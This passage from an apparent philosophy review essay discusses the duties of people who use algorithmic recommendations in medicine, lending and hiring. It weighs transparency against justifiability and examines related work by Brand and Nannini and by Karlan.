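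One of their examples concerns a man with late-stage cancer in whose culture shared meals are central, and who sees little point in living if he can't enjoy food. His doctor leans towards chemotherapy, which would give him more time but ruin his appetite and blister his mouth. An automated system recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity, which happens to correlate with factors relevant to the decision. A transparent system would show the doctor that it had used his ethnicity, which might only make her suspicious, while a justifiable one would remind her how much food matters to him, which she had overlooked.

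This seems right about that example, and it challenges the argument against opacity more than the duties themselves. A good argument given before the decision could help a decision-maker fulfil them. Suppose the lender's second program writes that the applicant has recovered from her illness but has not gone back to work, so the default is still evidence about her prospects. The officer can check this against the file. If it would persuade the officer without the score, she can refuse the loan with a clear conscience, and how the black box produced the score hardly matters.

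The danger is that such a program can write something plausible for almost any result. The defenders of justifiability reply that a bad recommendation will usually need a bad argument, with a false fact or a faulty step that an expert can catch. Their own loan example shows the limits of this reply. A bank rejects a black applicant with a credit score of 680, saying it requires 720, but it has been accepting similar white applicants with scores as low as 660. Either minimum would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. No single justification contains a mistake, and the loan officer could consider each applicant conscientiously while still carrying out a racist policy.

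The proposed remedy is to audit the justifications together and look for inconsistencies. That would expose this bank without opening the black box. But careful attention to each file would not be enough, because the lender would also have to compare cases. This is as much a problem for the duties of consideration as for justifiability.

### Replies and neighbouring work

No one seems to have published an extended reply to Grant and colleagues. Taylor's article, which appeared online twelve days after theirs, doesn't discuss it, and Hill doesn't cite them either. The lack of a reply is weak evidence about the quality of the argument, as a long list of citations would be.

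Two other works come close to the thesis without citing the paper. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, also move from a right to explanation to the duties of the people who use AI. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they hold that a moral duty must bind both parties so that they could trade places. A small-business owner who asks a bank to judge her application on its merits must accept that the banker could ask the same of her. Software can't trade places with anyone, so the duty stays with the banker. They argue that a banker whose only reason for a refusal is that the AI recommended it is acting as a tool of the system and no longer as an agent. Explanations matter because they let the banker examine the system's grounds and either adopt them as her own or reject them.

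This supports the idea that the fault lies in how the banker decides. But Brand and Nannini go too far when they call it arbitrary to endorse an opaque recommendation. If the banker knows that the model is right 94 percent of the time, she has quite a good reason to follow it, though not one that has much to do with this applicant. The duties of consideration describe that shortcoming better, because on that account the wrong lies in what the applicant fails to receive, not in the banker's loss of agency.

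Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, examines what the decision-maker loses. Hallie, a hiring manager who cares about fairness, receives more than 250 applications for one job. A program reduces them to fifteen, and she interviews six people and hires one who does well. If the program favours white-sounding male names, as human recruiters often do, she has acted against her own values without knowing it. Karlan calls such decisions inauthentic and sets aside how they might wrong the applicants. The duties of consideration suggest an answer, since more than 230 people sent Hallie applications that she never looked at. But she might not have read all the applications properly without the program either, and a tired manager's quick skim may be no better than the filter.
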